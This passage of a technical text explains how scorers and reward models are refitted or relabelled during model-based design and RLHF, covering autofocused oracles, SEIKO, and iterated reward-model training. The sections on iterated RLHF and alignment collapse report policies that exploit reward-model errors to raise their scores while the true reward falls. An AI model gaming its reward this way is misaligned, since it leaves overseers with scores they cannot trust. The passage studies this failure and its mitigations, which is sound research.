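Tripp and colleagues tested weighted retraining on penalized log P, the molecule objective described earlier. Their best score was 27.84 after 500 evaluations, while the best result they knew of from an earlier machine-learning method was 11.84 after about 5,000. ChemBO, a method with more built-in chemistry, reached 18.39 after 100 evaluations, which was better than weighted retraining after the same number. Weighting and retraining each helped, and combining them worked best.

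Very high log P values are undesirable in drugs, so these scores show how far the search could move, not how useful its molecules were. Retraining the generator also weakens it as a fixed standard of what is realistic, as happens with a moving reference policy. The results of COWBOYS with a fixed generator showed that retraining isn't always necessary.

### Refitting the scorer without new labels

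Users who can't measure anything new can still refit the scorer, giving more weight to the old data most relevant to the current search. *Autofocused oracles for model-based design* (Fannjiang and Listgarten, 2020) does this at every round of the search. It weights each training example by the probability that the search would now generate it, divided by its probability under the original data distribution.

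In the running example, a search that moves right would give more weight to the data near x = 1. A line fitted only to the data between 0.8 and 1 predicts 1.30 at x = 2, where the original line predicts 1.54 and the true value is 1.00. At x = 10, the new line still predicts 5.70, but the true value is −15. Refitting makes the scorer more accurate just beyond the data but adds no information about distant candidates.

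It also reduces the amount of data in use, here by 80%. With very unequal weights, a few examples can determine the whole fit, so Fannjiang and Listgarten raise each weight to the power 0.2 in their main experiment, which turns a weight of 1,000 into about 4. They also recommend combining the method with one that keeps the search near the data, such as CbAS.

They trained the scorer on the 80% of superconductors with the lowest critical temperatures, then tested six search methods with and without refitting it. Refitting raised the median and maximum true values of the selected designs for all six methods. With CbAS, the median rose from 51.5 to 76.4 kelvin, and the share of selected designs that beat the best training example rose from 0.11% to 3.78%. With another method, the median rose from 43.4 to 71.4 kelvin, even though the correlation between predicted and true values fell from 0.92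 to 0.65. The true values came from a fitted model, so this evidence has the same weakness as other superconductor results.

In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) apply the same idea to language models. If the current policy is ten times as likely as the original to give each of the two answers in a comparison, that comparison gets a weight of 100. They retrain the reward model after a set number of policy updates and report better summaries and chatbot answers than with standard training or DPO.

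Ackermann and colleagues show why more data from the original policy wouldn't have the same effect. If the reward model can't represent people's preferences exactly, unlimited data from that policy would give the best approximation for its own answers, which is generally not the best approximation for the current policy's answers. The weights wouldn't improve a reward model that could represent the preferences exactly, just as they wouldn't improve a quadratic fitted to the noiseless data in the running example.

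### Exploring only among valid designs

An uncertainty bonus alone would lead a search towards nonsense, because nonsense is usually the least familiar. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Feedback Efficient Online Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, avoid this by being optimistic about a design's value and conservative about whether it is valid. Their method, SEIKO, generates designs with a diffusion model, measures them, and refits a scorer r̂ and an uncertainty estimate ĝ. It then fine-tunes the diffusion model to maximize

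average of (r̂ + ĝ) − α × (KL divergence from the original model) − β × (KL divergence from the previous round's model)

and repeats. The first KL term keeps the designs realistic, and ideal training never generates a design that the original model couldn't. The second limits how far the model moves in one round.

BRAID, an offline method by some of the same researchers, subtracts ĝ where SEIKO adds it. In the earlier example, where design A had the higher predicted reward and design B the smaller uncertainty, BRAID favors B by 4.5 to 1. SEIKO, in its first round with α + β = 0.1, would favor A by about 245 to 1.

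BRAID's guaranteed limit on its shortfall depends on the uncertainty of the good designs it is compared with, which an offline user can't reduce. SEIKO's average shortfall over all rounds is at most twice the average uncertainty of the designs it generates, and measuring those designs reduces their uncertainty. If the reward is linear in known features, halving SEIKO's limit takes about four times as many rounds.

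Uehara and colleagues gave each method the same number of evaluations, 2,000 for fluorescent proteins and 15,360 for attractive images:

| Method | Protein score | Image score |
|---|---|---|
| Measure once, then fine-tune | 3.66 | 7.22 |
| Measure once, then guide sampling | 3.62 | 5.78 |
| Reinforcement learning on measured rewards | 3.63 | 6.13 |
| Repeated rounds, no bonus or second KL term | 3.62 | 6.24 |
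| SEIKO, bonus from features | 3.84 | 8.17 |
| SEIKO, bonus from an ensemble | 3.87 | 7.77 |

Repeated measurement alone didn't help, since the fourth method did no better than measuring once and fine-tuning. SEIKO adds both the bonus and the second KL term, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the bonus. The true scores again came from learned models.

### Refreshing a reward model during training

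Developers of language models routinely collect new preferences as the policy changes. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, developers who train on human feedback in production keep updating the preference data and reward models. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) names Claude and the Llama models as systems trained this way.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) measured how much collecting new labels reduces exploitation. The experiments ran four rounds with a small language model, collecting comparisons for 1,000 prompts in each round and treating a much larger reward model's scores as the true reward. In the first round, the true reward collapsed to below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. When each round restarted from the original policy, the true reward stayed positive by the fourth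 round, even at high divergences. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some exploitation remained.

Training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked best, partly because it had more data. But using only the latest comparisons also did much better than the first round with the same amount of data, so the source of the data matters too.

Restarting from the original policy in each round was the safest choice. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the latest policy, it exploited the reward model again in the second round. Fresh labels improved the reward model, but the policy's average true reward never rose above zero in the third or fourth round.

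Most of these systems compare whatever answers the policy produces. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) argues for choosing the comparisons that most reduce uncertainty about the reward. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to a 9-billion-parameter model. They used an ensemble's uncertainty to help choose which answers to compare, and updated the policy and reward model after every 64 comparisons. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, their method matched offline training on 200,000.

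This result is better than that of Gleave and Irving, who found that choosing comparisons by disagreement worked no better than choosing them at random. But the tenfold saving comes from the whole method, including its frequent updates. Asghari and colleagues also extrapolate to a 1,000-fold saving at a million comparisons. A larger reward model replaced the human raters.

### When retraining makes an error worse

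New labels help only if the scorer can represent the pattern in them. Suppose we use the line fitted to 1,000 points in [0, 1] to choose the first new measurement from [0, 10]. The line is highest at x = 10, where the true value is −15. Adding this point makes the fitted line slope down, so the next search selects x = 0, where the true value is 0. A measurement there hardly changes the line, so the search stays at x = 0, which is worse than the best point in the original data.

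*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) studies a related failure in which a policy exploits a reward model's errors and retraining on the resulting answers reinforces those errors. In the paper's small simulations, this was especially likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true objective, and a larger reward model could greatly reduce the problem.

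They trace the failure to a term missing from standard training, which treats the reward model as fixed even though the policy's answers affect its next version. Their correction penalizes answers that the reward model overrates and would rate lower after training on them. Calculating it exactly requires the true reward, so they propose an estimate based on how the latest retraining changed the reward model's scores. If an answer's score fell from 5 to 4, the correction lowers it further, on the assumption that it is still too high.

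Gauthier and colleagues tested both versions on a 1-billion-parameter language model, with another model judging answers to 817 questions. The version that used the true preferences beat standard training by 440 wins to 256. The version a developer could use won by 242 to 201, with 374 ties. For that second result, the reported p-value of 0.029 is one-sided, and a two-sided test would give about 0.06, so this evidence is weak.

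### What a measurement is worth

A measurement is worth making if the expected gain from better decisions exceeds its cost. In the example with A and B, a separate test of B has a 50% chance of changing the choice, and a changed choice gains 0.2 per use, so the expected gain is 0.1 per use. If the test costs 5 in the same units, it is worth running only if the choice will be used more than 50 times. A test that can't change the choice has no value, even when the candidate is very uncertain.

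A scorer can also make measurements go further by screening candidates first. In the neural-network test by Ma and Zhao, random sampling needs 100 true evaluations on average to find a design in the top 1%. When an audited scorer picks the best of 100 candidates, its choice is in the top 1% about a quarter of the time, so finding one takes only about four evaluations. This is the 25-fold saving mentioned earlier. It leaves out 200 training labels and 120 evaluations for the audit, a fixed cost that matters less in larger projects:

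| Top designs needed | Evaluations per design, all costs included | Saving over random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 324 | None |
| 4 | 84 | 1.2-fold |
| 25 | 17 | 6-fold |
| 100 | 7 | 14-fold |
| 1,000 | 4.3 | 23-fold |

The saving depends on having an unlimited supply of easy-to-generate candidates. Ma and Zhao prove that if the user instead has to prove which item on a fixed list is best, and the items have nothing in common, a scorer can't reduce the number of evaluations, because every item needs its own.

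Which candidates to label depends on whether the new labels are for training a scorer or repairing one. When Ma and Zhao trained scorers from scratch by labelling only the candidates with the highest predictions, they needed 1,800 labels to get a scorer that could pass their strictest audit. They needed 600 when they labelled candidates at random, because the random labels also showed which other regions were poor. But when they deliberately damaged an accurate scorer by raising some of its predictions, they could repair it with 50 to 530 measurements by correcting the highest predictions first. Correcting predictions at random failed to repair it within 6,400 measurements.

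### When new labels do not help

New labels can't correct a scorer's error if the evaluator providing them makes the same error. If a judge prefers long answers regardless of quality, more of its labels only teach the scorer that preference more precisely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that feedback from AI judges is easy to scale but may inherit the judges' biases. The language-model experiments in this section can't measure this problem because they treat another model's preferences as the truth.

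Optimism is also unsuitable when a single bad trial is unacceptable. SEIKO's guarantee covers only the average over all rounds, so it allows an occasional disaster. Small steps are safer if the true objective can't change too quickly. With the earlier limit of one unit of value per unit of distance, a trial at x = 1.5 can't have a value below 0.25. If even a small step could cause serious harm, the system can ask a person instead, as the imitator proposed by Cohen and colleagues does.

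Recording a scorer's own predictions as measurements adds no new labels and only makes a wrong ranking look more certain. Ma and Zhao therefore allow predictions to guide the search and even to train the scorer, but count only true evaluations as evidence for the final choice. In one of their tests, a search that used a biased scorer without checking its predictions gave a value of 0.43 for a design whose true value was 0.34.
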